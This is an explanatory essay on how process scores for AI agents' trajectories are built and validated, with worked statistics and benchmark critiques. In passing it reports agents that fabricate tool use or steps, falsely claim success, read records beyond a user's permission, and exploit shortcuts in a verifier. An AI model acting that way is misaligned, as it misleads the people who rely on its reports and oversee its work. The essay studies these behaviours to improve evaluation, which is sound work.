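# Validating process-quality scores for AI agents, and the problem of self-scored evaluation

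## What is a process score, and who gives it?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to what they return. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes the cycle that most current agents follow. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, checks it and carries it out, and the result becomes part of its next observation. A process score is a number that rates how the agent carried out the task, based on the record of the run and not on the result alone. Evaluators use such scores mostly during development, before anyone knows what the agent's work will lead to in real use.

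Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, gave agents a Python project with an unfixed bug, the bug report, and tools for reading files and running code. The agents had to write a regression test, a small program that fails while the bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. In a typical run, an agent might read the report, open a few files, write a test, run it and see it fail. The test should fail at this stage, so the agent submits it. But this test fails only because it expects a value that no version of the code would return, so it will still fail after the fix.

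The trajectory of such a run is its full record (the agent's messages, its actions and what the environment returned). The visible outcome is the result the evaluation reports at the end. Here, the submitted test ran and failed on the buggy code, as it should. The deployment outcome is what happens when somebody uses the work. In this case, a maintainer fixes the bug, the test still fails, and she spends an afternoon looking for a fault that doesn't exist. A process score could have revealed the problem before anyone used the test, because the trajectory shows that the agent never compared its error message with the one in the bug report.

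Cases like this are common. Of 1,255 runs, 722 ended with a test that ran and failed on the buggy code. Yan and colleagues then ran those tests against the real fix, which the agents had not seen, and against an unrelated change to the same project. Only 208 of the 722 (28.8%) passed with the fix and kept failing under the unrelated change. A useful test had to produce the visible outcome, a failure on the buggy code, but that outcome was a poor guide to whether a test was useful. The replay only approximates deployment, because no maintainer worked with the tests.

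Other developers of testing agents have had the same problem with tests that fail for the wrong reason. The scoring rubric in *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives full marks only to a test whose failure points to the bug, and fewer to one that fails because of an import error, a faulty setup or an assertion that is always false. *ReProAgent* (2026), a system that writes tests to expose bugs, reviews a failing test again before accepting it.

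An agent's own report of success is not an outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A good evaluation checks the database. Even that check covers only the visible outcome, not whether the traveller gets to the right city on the right day.

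### Why deployment outcomes are scarce

Deployment outcomes are mostly impossible to measure during development, even if they are what people care about. Some of the reasons still apply after release.

Outcomes come late. The value of a regression test becomes clear only when someone fixes the bug, which may happen next week or never. Anthropic estimates that even an A/B test on live users takes days or weeks to reach a clear result, and it requires a finished product with enough traffic.

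The outcomes that matter most are often rare. If one run in a thousand deletes a customer's data, a team would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Runs are also expensive, and ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract on long agent tasks, lists both their cost and small samples among the field's standing difficulties.

Deployment outcomes also have many causes besides the agent. A customer who leaves after talking to a support agent may have found the agent useless or found a cheaper supplier. Anthropic describes live monitoring signals as noisy and lacking a ground truth for grading, and user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems.

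Monitoring also finds a problem only after it has reached users. Releasing an agent and measuring the harm afterward is not acceptable if the agent sends payments or gives medical advice. Xu notes the same obstacles in training agents by trial and error, where rewards arrive late, each attempt costs money, and safety limits what the agent may try.

### The case for scoring process

The trajectory, by contrast, is available as soon as the run ends. Evaluators have nevertheless concentrated on results. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises this habit in the evaluation of software agents. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a position paper in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, makes the fullest argument for changing it. The paper argues that evaluation for critical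 uses such as medicine, law and finance must cover process as well as results.

They start from the fact that an agent can reach a correct answer by a bad route. It may take the answer from a search snippet without opening the source, recall a fact that happens to still be current, or make two errors that cancel out. The answer scores as correct, which gives the evaluator false confidence in a method that will fail on another task. When it fails, nobody can tell which component was at fault. And when other work relies on information from agents, an unverified claim enters that work looking like a verified one.

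The proposed remedy is a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the agent's trajectory. A domain expert writes down how an agent ought to solve a given task and turns this into the questions. A language model acting as judge reads the whole trajectory and answers them. The compliance score is the percentage of YES answers, optionally with more weight on riskier steps.

Gritta and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They wrote 99 checklist questions for 15 tasks from GAIA, a public set of research questions for AI assistants. Because some GAIA answers have leaked onto the internet, they also wrote 5 new tasks, with 34 checklist questions. The agents that attempted the tasks were built on three OpenAI models, all now well behind the frontier. One of the three, GPT-4.1, was also the judge that produced the figures below.

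| Agent's model | Weighted compliance, GAIA | Correct answers, GAIA | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Correct answers, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 53.3% | 79.8 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 33.3% | 79.6 | 60% |
| o3-mini | 44.3 | 40.0% | 39.7 | 40% |

On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-4.1-mini but had far lower compliance. Compliance and correctness also diverged on one of the new tasks, where agents had to identify a Formula 1 race from a driver's famous remark, then find the total points scored by drivers over 28 in the next race. The o3-mini agent skipped the step of looking up the season's calendar, invented the next race, and pretended to run code to add up the points. It scored 25 for compliance and got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1-mini followed the steps methodically and scored 97, but it picked the wrong drivers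 and also got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored 84 because it added the points itself when the protocol required a code tool.

The main objection to process scores is that they can penalize minor departures from the expected steps, such as adding a few numbers without a calculator. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It recommends grading what the agent produced in most cases. Gritta and colleagues reply, in effect, that the calculator step was mandatory and that someone who knows the domain should decide which steps are. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Anthropic's sample evaluation for a customer-service agent requires it to verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund. Skipping a step like that is a fault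 even when nothing goes wrong. But most steps matter only because they are supposed to make good results more likely, and for those we have to test whether the score predicts results.

The EACL study cannot answer that question, mainly because it measured no deployment outcomes. It also used only 15 tasks, and o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini differed by just one correct answer. It does show that a judge model can apply a checklist to trajectories hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and that compliance with the checklist does not always match correctness of the answer.

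### Who does the scoring

An evaluation involves at least four jobs: designing the test, running it, scoring the results and deciding what to publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) divides similar work into five stages, after a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice. One party can do all the jobs or several can share them, and there is no settled custom. NIST, the United States standards institute, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

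In a self-scored evaluation the scorer has a stake in the result. This happens in three ways, according to what else the scorer does.

The scorer may have designed the test. *IBIB* (2026) is a benchmark paper by employees of Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. They used their own private test material to rank eleven systems from other companies, including several competitors, and gave those companies no notice or right of reply. They disclose all of this and admit that readers cannot refute results from a private test. Readers can therefore discount the ranking, but they can't know by how much. Researchers with no commercial interest can also have a stake in the result, because those who design a test to demonstrate an effect would like to find it.

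The team that scores an agent may also have built it. Anthropic recommends that product teams write and run most of the evaluation tasks for their own agents, because they are closest to the users. This is sensible for finding faults during development, but the team's stake in the results begins to matter when its scores support a release or a public claim. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 published results and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings. That party was usually an outsider, but the developer was the only source for 15.1% of pairings on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Because the data came partly from public leaderboards, developers' share of all evaluation, published or not, is probably larger. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessment of the most capable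 systems remains voluntary and concentrated among a few developers.

The scorer may also be the model that did the work. This arrangement is cheap, and it arises easily as automatic grading spreads. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes that evaluations graded automatically, often by a language model, are increasingly central to how organisations compare systems. In the EACL study, GPT-4.1 judged its own trajectories along with the others. Human annotators agreed with it on 94% to 99% of checklist questions, depending on the agent and the set of tasks, so there is little sign that self-scoring distorted the results. Factual yes-or-no questions leave a judge less room for favouritism than a request to rate overall quality would. Yan and colleagues also used some models as both agents and judges, but they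 determined which tests were useful by executing code, so no judge could influence that result.

These forms can combine. A company may design a test, run its own agent on it and have its own model score the results, which gives the company three separate incentives to favor the same outcome.

### Correlation, AUC, intervals and kappa

Most evidence about process scores is reported using four statistics, one of which is correlation. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation, from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together exactly). Yan and colleagues had one judge score the same runs twice, once with the real bug fix visible and once without it. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.87, so the judge ranked the runs in much the same way both times. Scores can correlate highly without being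 equal. If one judge gives every run ten points more than another judge does, their scores still correlate perfectly.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score separates good runs from bad ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one good run and one bad run in which the good run scores higher, with ties counted as half. If three good runs score 5, 4 and 2 and two bad runs score 3 and 1, the good run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The judge just mentioned reached 0.728 at picking out the useful tests without seeing the fix, and 0.744 when it saw the fix. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show where to set a pass mark.

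A 95% interval shows how far off a figure might be because the sample was limited. Over many repeated samples, the method that produces it would capture the true value about 95% of the time. The interval for the gain from 0.728 to 0.744 runs from −0.012 to +0.043. This includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gain, but they don't show that there was none. Small samples give wide intervals. GPT-4.1 got 8 of 15 GAIA tasks correct (53.3%), and Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives an interval of roughly 30% to 75%. GPT-4.1-mini got 5 of 15 correct, with an interval of about 15% to 58%.

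Cohen's kappa measures how far two scorers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose that two scorers each sort 100 runs into good and bad. Both call 40 of them good and both call another 40 bad. On the remaining 20 they differ, ten in each direction, so each scorer has called 50 runs good. The observed agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.8. Two scorers who handed out those labels at random would both say "good" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both say "bad" in another 0.25, which makes an expected agreement of 0.5. Kappa is the agreement achieved above chance, divided by the most that was achievable above chance:

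κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If both scorers called 90 runs in 100 good, chance alone would give an agreement of 0.82, so an observed 0.8 would be slightly worse than chance. Raw percentages like those in the EACL study therefore call for caution. For GPT-4.1's own GAIA runs, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97.6% of questions, but the judge answered YES about 83% of the time. If the humans said YES equally often, chance would account for an agreement of about 0.72, and kappa would be roughly 0.91, which is still very high. Kappa does not measure whether the scorers are right, since two judges who both mistake any failing test for a good one will agree perfectly.

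## How is an agent's process scored?

Process-scoring methods differ in how much judgement they need after a run. A program can count repeated commands in a log without understanding the task, while a judge model has to decide whether a search was sensible. Even the count depends on a person having decided that repeated commands are bad. Every method also needs a good record of the run. Xu lists the completeness of that record among the things an evaluation should report, along with success, cost and safety violations.

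### Behaviour counters

A behaviour counter reads the log of tool calls and applies a fixed rule to it. A typical counter is the loop rate, which one can define as

loop rate = (tool calls that repeat an earlier call with nothing changed in between) / (all tool calls)

If an agent makes 20 calls and 5 of them rerun a test on code it has not touched since the last run, its loop rate is 5/20, or 0.25. The result depends on what counts as a repeat. If the program counts only identical commands as repeats, an agent that keeps rewording the same search has a loop rate of zero. Some repeats are sensible, such as checking every minute whether a slow job has finished.

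*Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses six counters to help predict an agent's score on a whole benchmark from a few of its tasks. The first three are the number of steps, the share of tool calls that fail, and the share that check something. The next two are how evenly the calls spread over reading, writing, checking and other uses, and whether the agent wrote anything when the task required it. The last is the share of edits that the agent made after reading the relevant material and then checked successfully. In the paper's example, an agent reads some files, creates a document and reads it back. It takes eight steps, none of its eight calls fails, one call in eight is a check (0.125), and its only edit meets both conditions of the last counter (1/1). The counters can't show whether the agent would have noticed a mistake when it read the document back. Guo and colleagues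 warn that a low number of steps may mean the agent gave up early.

Counters can be combined into one score. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a Trajectory Quality Score (TQS) for coding agents from seven measures with hand-set weights. The largest weight, 0.30, goes to a fall in the variety of characters in what the agent sees, on the theory that a good agent narrows its attention to the relevant code. They acknowledge that an agent stuck in a loop produces the same pattern, so they added a separate penalty for loops and other bad habits. But that penalty has a weight of only 0.10, and loops can account for at most 0.3 of it. When all seven measures apply, a run full of repeated commands therefore loses at most 0.03 from its total score through this penalty, though some other measures may fall too.

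Even so, TQS reflects real differences between runs. Two runs fixed the same bug, one in 36 steps and the other in 73 with many interrupted commands, and their scores differed by 0.36. Among 413,278 scored runs, the share that solved the task rose from 54.1% in the lowest tenth by TQS to 86.9% in the highest. Some of this rise comes from how TQS was built, since Li, Liu and colleagues kept a measure only if it usually ranked a passing run above a failing run on the same task.

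### Agreement with a reference plan

Unlike counters, comparison with a reference run requires a view of how a particular task should be done. The evaluator writes down a good route, or records a successful one, and compares the agent's run with it. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) describes two recent examples. TRAJECT-Bench checks whether the agent chose the right tools, gave them the right arguments and used them in the right order. AgentLens compares runs on software tasks with successful reference runs to find wasted effort and good results that came from poor work.

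The simplest process score is the share of reference steps that the agent carried out. An agent that completes four steps of a five-step plan gets 0.8. An agent that solves the task using steps that aren't in the plan may get close to zero, which is why Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence.

A known solution can also serve as the reference. For *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in software projects, so they knew where each repair belonged. They used this knowledge to choose good actions for training examples. An action gained credit if it improved the test results, moved the agent closer to the relevant functions, matched the direction of the hidden repair or revealed useful information. It lost credit for using many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and for redundant behaviour such as rereading a file. The score is a weighted sum of these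 six terms. The score can separate useful files from useless ones, which a loop counter cannot do. But it requires a known solution, and an agent that found a different valid repair would lose credit for it.

### Deterministic checks of the recorded state

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the reference route with conditions that any route must meet. A reviewed file, called a contract, specifies where the agent must look, which records each person may see, and which records existed at the date in question. A program compares the log of the agent's searches and fetched records with the contract. It uses no judge model and always gives the same log the same score.

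Flynt tested the method on a simulated company with 72 people, nine systems such as Slack and email, and 22,530 events over 60 days. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 96 questions: 30 about whether an employee could have known something by a certain date, 27 about whether one event would have happened without another, and 39 about whether something had happened at all. Each run received an answer score and a trajectory score. For the 39 questions about whether something had happened, the trajectory score counts for 70% of the total, because a "no" is poorly supported unless the agent looked where the thing would have been. The program then multiplies the total by (1 − v)², where v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke a rule about access or dates. A v of 0.25 reduces the score to 56% of its original value, and a v of 0.5 reduces it to 25%.

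In one case, the agent had to find out whether an employee was involved in creating a wiki page on a given day. It answered no without opening the page that proved otherwise. Its answer score was 0 and its trajectory score was 0.273, for a total of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two judge models scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

Flynt presents this as evidence against judges, but the comparison was uneven. The judges were given only the question and the agent's written answer, while the program had the log and the correct answer. A judge with the log might have detected the missing page. An ordinary answer key would also have marked the response wrong, without checking the agent's process. The best reason to check evidence is that an agent can reach a right answer from evidence it should not have used. None of Flynt's three worked cases shows this, because the agent's answer was wrong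 in each.

Flynt's access checks do catch violations that an answer key can't. In one run, the agent was asked whether a human resources employee could have known about a design discussion. It opened meeting transcripts that her role did not permit her to read, and the program recorded seven violations. A company would want to know about them whatever the agent answered. The published total for this run is 0.230, which equals the trajectory part alone (0.6 × 0.384), so Flynt seems to have left out the penalty for the violations.

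Checks of this kind miss any information that reached the agent outside the logged calls, and they don't show whether the agent understood what it opened. If the reviewer leaves a place where the agent should have looked out of the contract, the agent's score doesn't drop when it ignores that place. The test was small, with one model and synthetic questions. On two of the three kinds of question, the agent's answers scored lower with access to the company's records than without it, so it is unclear how well these questions measure the use of evidence.

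### Progress measured by a verifier

Some tasks provide a numerical result after every attempt. Li, Yang and colleagues gave seven models 36 long AI research tasks, such as training a better model or speeding up code for graphics processors. Each model had three runs per task, with 2 to 12 hours for each run. An automatic verifier used a scale from 0 to 1 to score the versions that the agent saved during each run, relative to a deliberately weak starting version and an expert's solution. The researchers computed three process measures from these scores.

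"Solution framing" measures how soon the agent finds something good. The program takes the best score so far at each of 20 positions, averages it over the first five, the next five and the last ten, and then averages those three numbers. Suppose an agent saves four versions scoring 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, then stops. Its best score so far is 0.2, then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 for the remaining positions. The three averages are 0.48, 0.60 and 0.60, so the agent scores 0.56. An agent that reached 0.6 with its first version would have scored 0.60.

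"Execution" is the share of saved versions that run and produce correct results, with less credit for a version if builds failed on the way to it. One failed build reduces the credit to 0.85, and four or more reduce it to 0.50. "Feedback control" combines how much of its best result the agent keeps at the end with how fully and quickly it recovers after a change that worsens the result. The agent in the example finishes at its best score and recovers from the fall to 0.3 in one step, so it scores 1.0. If it had needed two steps, it would have scored 0.75.

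These measures can show differences between models with similar final scores. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had average results of 0.663 and 0.652, and both scored 0.555 for solution framing. But GPT-5.5 scored higher for execution (0.958 against 0.889), and Gemini scored higher for feedback control (0.920 against 0.858).

However, Gemini's advantage is doubtful. When a run never gets worse, there is nothing to recover from, so the feedback score measures only how much of its best result the agent kept. Gemini saved an average of 2.54 scored versions per run, so its results had few chances to get worse. Claude Opus 4.7 saved 11.64 and had the same feedback score, 0.920. When their results did get worse, Claude earned 71% of the available credit for recovery and Gemini earned 32%. Li, Yang and colleagues warn that a short run can score well on feedback control without showing that the agent can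 recover.

The verifier also determines both the process measures and the final result, so the two are bound to be related. An agent that tricks the verifier improves its measured solution framing just as an agent that improves the code does. In the study, a judge model classified 16 of the 252 best solutions as exploiting shortcuts in the evaluation. Most office tasks have no verifier that could score each step.

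### Rubrics applied by a judge

For work without a verifier, evaluators can write a rubric, a list of criteria with levels, and have a judge apply it to the trajectory. The yes-or-no checklists of Gritta and colleagues are a simple version. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores every turn of a run, where a turn is one cycle of thought, action and result. Its benchmark has 320 tasks, 40 in each of eight fields including finance, law and travel. Agents work on them using simulated services such as email, calendars and shops.

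Each run gets two scores. The task score rates the result, with 80% for completing the task and 20% for coping with tool errors, and it drops to zero if the agent does something unsafe. The process score rates each turn on four dimensions:

- goal alignment (g): whether the agent is working on the right thing
- efficiency (e): whether it avoids wasted steps
- information utilization (i): whether it uses what it has found
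- result verification (v): whether it checks its results

Each task has its own rubric, which describes five levels for each dimension. In one task, the agent must reconcile sales records from three files. To reach the top level for verification, it must check, for example, that the matched and unmatched transactions add up to the total. An agent at the bottom level presents impossible totals as correct. Human experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest following the same pattern, and human reviewers corrected them. Claude Opus 4.8 is also the judge, and it is one of the models the benchmark evaluates.

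The judge gives each dimension a value from 0 to 1, and the score for the turn is

turn score = g × (0.40e + 0.40i + 0.20v)

For a turn with e = 0.5, i = 0.75 and v = 0.25, the part in brackets is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.55. The turn scores 0.55 if the agent is fully on target (g = 1) and 0.165 if it has mostly lost sight of the goal (g = 0.3). Wu and colleagues multiply by goal alignment because they see no value in doing the wrong thing efficiently.

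The process score for the run is the plain average over its turns. In one published run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university experiment about a fish bag and calculate the bag's volume:

| Turn | What the agent did | g | e | i | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the experiment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.860 |
| 2 | Opened a relevant page, took only part of the information | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.630 |
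| 3 | Opened an irrelevant page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
| 4 | Found the right source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 5 | Compared it with other sources | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 6 | Gave the correct answer after a check | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.940 |

The average is 0.662. Without the third turn it would have been 0.781, so one wrong page lowered the score by about 0.12. In a run of 60 turns of otherwise similar quality, the same mistake would lower it by about 0.01. A serious error in a long run can therefore have almost no effect on the process score.

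The verification score stays at 0.5 until the last turn because that is the default for earlier turns, including the fifth, where the agent was comparing sources. Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that verification is the main weakness of current agents. Agents may well check too little, but the default also keeps their verification scores low.

### The double threshold and lucky passes

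A ClawTrack run passes only if its task score is at least 0.75 and its process score is at least 0.60. Wu and colleagues call a run a lucky pass when the result is good but the process is poor. In one such run, the agent got a perfect task score but only 0.38 for process, because it ran irrelevant searches from the fifth turn to the twelfth before it came across the answer.

They report that the double threshold filters out 21.2% of passes as lucky. This probably means that about a fifth of the runs with good results fell short on process, but they give the figure only once and don't give the number of runs behind it. The average process scores of the 20 models on the 229 tasks without images or video lie between 0.449 and 0.670, so many runs probably fall close to 0.60, and a slightly different threshold could change the share of lucky passes considerably.

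Calling a pass "lucky" implies that the agent would do worse next time. ClawTrack could test this, since each agent attempted every task three times. If the label is right, agents with a lucky pass should fail more often on their other two attempts at the task than agents with a sound pass. Wu and colleagues say that the process score predicts consistency, but they publish no figures for this comparison.

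### What the reliability figures show

Wu and colleagues tested in three ways whether different scorers agree. In one test, three professionals used the rubrics to score the same 50 turns and reached a kappa of 0.874. This high agreement shows that trained people apply the same rubric in much the same way, but not that other experts would have written a similar rubric.

The judge's scores for those turns correlated at 0.912 with the three humans' average scores. So the judge model can apply these rubrics in place of people, at least on a sample of 50 turns. Agreement was lowest for verification (0.886), where the scorer has to decide how much checking is enough.

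Wu and colleagues also had four models judge identical trajectories. The correlation between pairs of judges averaged 0.81 and was highest, at 0.871, between two Gemini models. They infer that the rubrics, rather than the judges' own leanings, determine the scores. But four language models may share the same leanings, so to establish this they would have to compare these judges with judges that had no rubric. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that two judges pass the same runs, because one may score consistently lower than the other.

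Scorers can agree on a score that doesn't measure anything that matters, so evidence that the ClawTrack score matters must come from its relation to something else. Wu and colleagues offer two such relations.

ClawTrack's process score has a correlation of 0.466 with task success. Agents that work better by its standards tend to get better results, but the score accounts for only about 22% of the variation in success (0.466 squared). Wu and colleagues take the moderate correlation as a sign that process is a separate quality worth measuring, but the correlation alone could equally mean that the process score is a noisy measure of success. Some of the correlation is also built in, because Claude had the reference solution when it wrote the rubrics, and the top levels for the final turn describe a correct and complete answer. Task success here is also a visible outcome inside a simulation,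 whereas Yan and colleagues' replay of regression tests against the real bug fix came closer to measuring a consequence in use.

### The training experiment

The other relation comes from training. If the process score picks out good work, then models should learn more from runs with high scores. Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 runs by strong models on three other benchmarks. They trained three Qwen3 models of different sizes on 5,000 of these runs, chosen either at random from those with correct results or by taking the highest process scores among them. They then tested the models on 229 ClawTrack tasks, with three attempts each:

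| Model | Training runs | Tasks passed at least once | Average task score | Average process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | random correct | 34 | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-14B | highest process score | 44 | 0.410 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3-30B | random correct | 57 | 0.479 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3-30B | highest process score | 73 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | random correct | 67 | 0.551 | 0.407 |
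| Qwen3-Next-80B | highest process score | 86 | 0.637 | 0.569 |

The numbers of tasks passed are almost certainly counts out of 229, although other tables in the paper report the same measure as percentages. If 86 were a percentage, a small Qwen model would be ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which leads the benchmark with 76.4%. If the numbers are counts, the gains of 10, 16 and 19 tasks are about 4, 7 and 8 percentage points.

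The models learned to imitate runs that the ClawTrack judge scored highly, and then needed a process score of at least 0.60 from the same judge to pass a task. They could have passed more tasks just by learning the style it rewards. But the average task score, which does not include the process score, also rose by 0.08 to 0.09 for all three models. This is the best evidence in the paper that the process score measures something useful.

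That rise has other possible explanations. Wu and colleagues do not report matching the two sets of training runs by task or by source, so the high-scoring runs may have come from more suitable tasks. One of the three sources, WildClawBench, also supplied some of the tasks they adapted for ClawTrack. If the judge favoured runs from that source, the selected runs would have resembled the test more closely.

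Li, Liu and colleagues used a cleaner design for TQS. They trained models on three groups of 1,024 successful runs each, drawn from the top of their ranking, from the bottom, and at random, and balanced the groups by source and by coverage of tasks and projects. They then tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, where the tests supplied with each task determine whether a repair works, independently of TQS. The models trained on the top group did best. This supports the general idea that some process scores can identify runs worth learning from, but it doesn't confirm ClawTrack's score, because TQS measures different things.

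### Which choices belong to the designers

Much of a process score depends on choices that the data don't determine. Wu and colleagues drew their four dimensions from earlier work on agents and acknowledge that they left out others, such as creativity and communication with the user. A hospital might want a dimension for whether the agent asks permission, and a research group might care little about efficiency.

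Wu and colleagues give verification a weight of only 0.20 because not every turn has something to verify. That is a fair reason, but they could also have left verification out of those turns and given it full weight in the others. With equal weights, the example turn above would score 0.50 instead of 0.55. Multiplying by goal alignment affects the score much more than the choice of weights. When g is 0.3, the turn scores 0.165, but a plain average of all four dimensions would give it 0.45.

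The pass mark of 0.60 is also arbitrary. Wu and colleagues used 0.65 to select runs for training because they wanted better examples. A team that screens agents for medical work could reasonably set it even higher, and would then find more lucky passes in the same runs.

Designers can at least report how much their choices affect the results. Li, Liu and colleagues varied three of the seven TQS weights one at a time and found that 93.1% to 99.6% of the 1,024 top runs stayed in the selection. Wu and colleagues tried other ways of averaging over turns and found no improvement, but they report no such test for the dimension weights or thresholds.

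## How can a process score be validated before deployment?

A process score can measure the wrong thing even if it stays stable under every change of weights. A team needs evidence for four separate claims before relying on the score.

The rubric must cover the quality it names, which psychologists call content validity. A rubric for verification that rewards rerunning a test, but ignores whether the failure matches the bug report, covers only part of verification. People who know the task usually judge content validity by reading the rubric. The score must also separate known good runs from known bad ones, for instance a sound run and a copy of it with one mistake planted. It must predict a consequence that somebody cares about, which is predictive validity. Finally, it must add to what the team already knows from existing measures, which is incremental validity. A score that only repeats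 the visible outcome may predict the consequence quite well, but the team already had that information.

These claims all concern construct validity, the degree to which a score supports conclusions about what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two further checks. Different measures of one quality should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). A verification score that rises and falls with run length would fail the discriminant check. Wu and colleagues used the same idea to interpret ClawTrack's correlation with task success.

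AI benchmarks often come without such evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, including those whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Some 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the closest published figure to a measure of predictive validity. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52. The review stops at 2024, before the process scores described above appeared.

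### Expert labels

The usual test of a judge is whether it agrees with people who know the task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is an early collection of expert labels for agents that use web browsers. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by agents built on four models. For each run, they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated actions in a loop. Twelve judge models then rated the runs.

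No judge reached 70% precision on success. Experts found that about 30% of the runs the best judge called successful had failed. Some judges accepted the agent's own account. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and never managed it, but wrote that it had. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

The fixed rules supplied with the benchmarks made the opposite error. They had 83.8% precision but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the bare name. Such errors can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts judged that GPT-4o had completed more tasks, 42.3% against 33.3%.

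Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a judge with four different views of the browser. It did worse on the two questions about process, which covered side effects and repetition, than on the question about success. When it reported a side effect, it was right about 7% of the time. Its reports of repetition were right 78% to 93% of the time, but it found only 17% to 59% of the cases. A program that counts repeated commands might well have detected repetition better.

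These judges are now old, and researchers have since collected labels for single steps as well as whole runs. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled every step and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). They could see suggestions from language models, which may have made their labels more alike, though the paper presents evidence that they kept their own judgement. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on whether a run succeeded in 88.4% of 931 runs. Since 52.8% of those runs were successes, the kappa would also be about 0.77. In both studies, annotators disagreed on roughly one verdict in nine before discussion, so a judge that differs from the final label about as often is not clearly worse than an expert.

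Automatic judges tend to agree less with people when the labels become finer. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compared two automatic judges with people on 128 runs. The judge that read whole runs agreed with them substantially. The judge that rated each step agreed less (kappa 0.51 to 0.61), mainly because it was too lenient. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a model labelled what an agent was doing at each of 56 steps. Their kappa was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.11 for grounding. These figures are rough because they come from one annotator and eight runs, but they matter because process rubrics often use terms like "planning" and "grounding". The much higher agreement on ClawTrack suggests that it helps to describe what every level looks like for each task.

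Even perfect agreement with experts would not show that a process score is related to any outcome, because the experts judge the same record that was scored.

### Planted faults

Researchers can avoid depending on opinion by making the faulty runs themselves. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a program that handles refund requests at a simulated support desk without error. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case on, and replies. A second program changes one step, for example by leaving out the eligibility check, and replays the run. Each faulty run therefore differs from its clean original only in the fault and its consequences.

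The originals matter because a judge can find many faults simply by being suspicious. Suppose a judge flags 45 of 50 faulty runs. Its recall, the share of faults it flags, is 0.90. If it also flags 40 of the 50 clean originals, the faults themselves account for very little of this. Paired discrimination, written Δ, is the difference between the two rates:

Δ = 45/50 − 40/50 = 0.10

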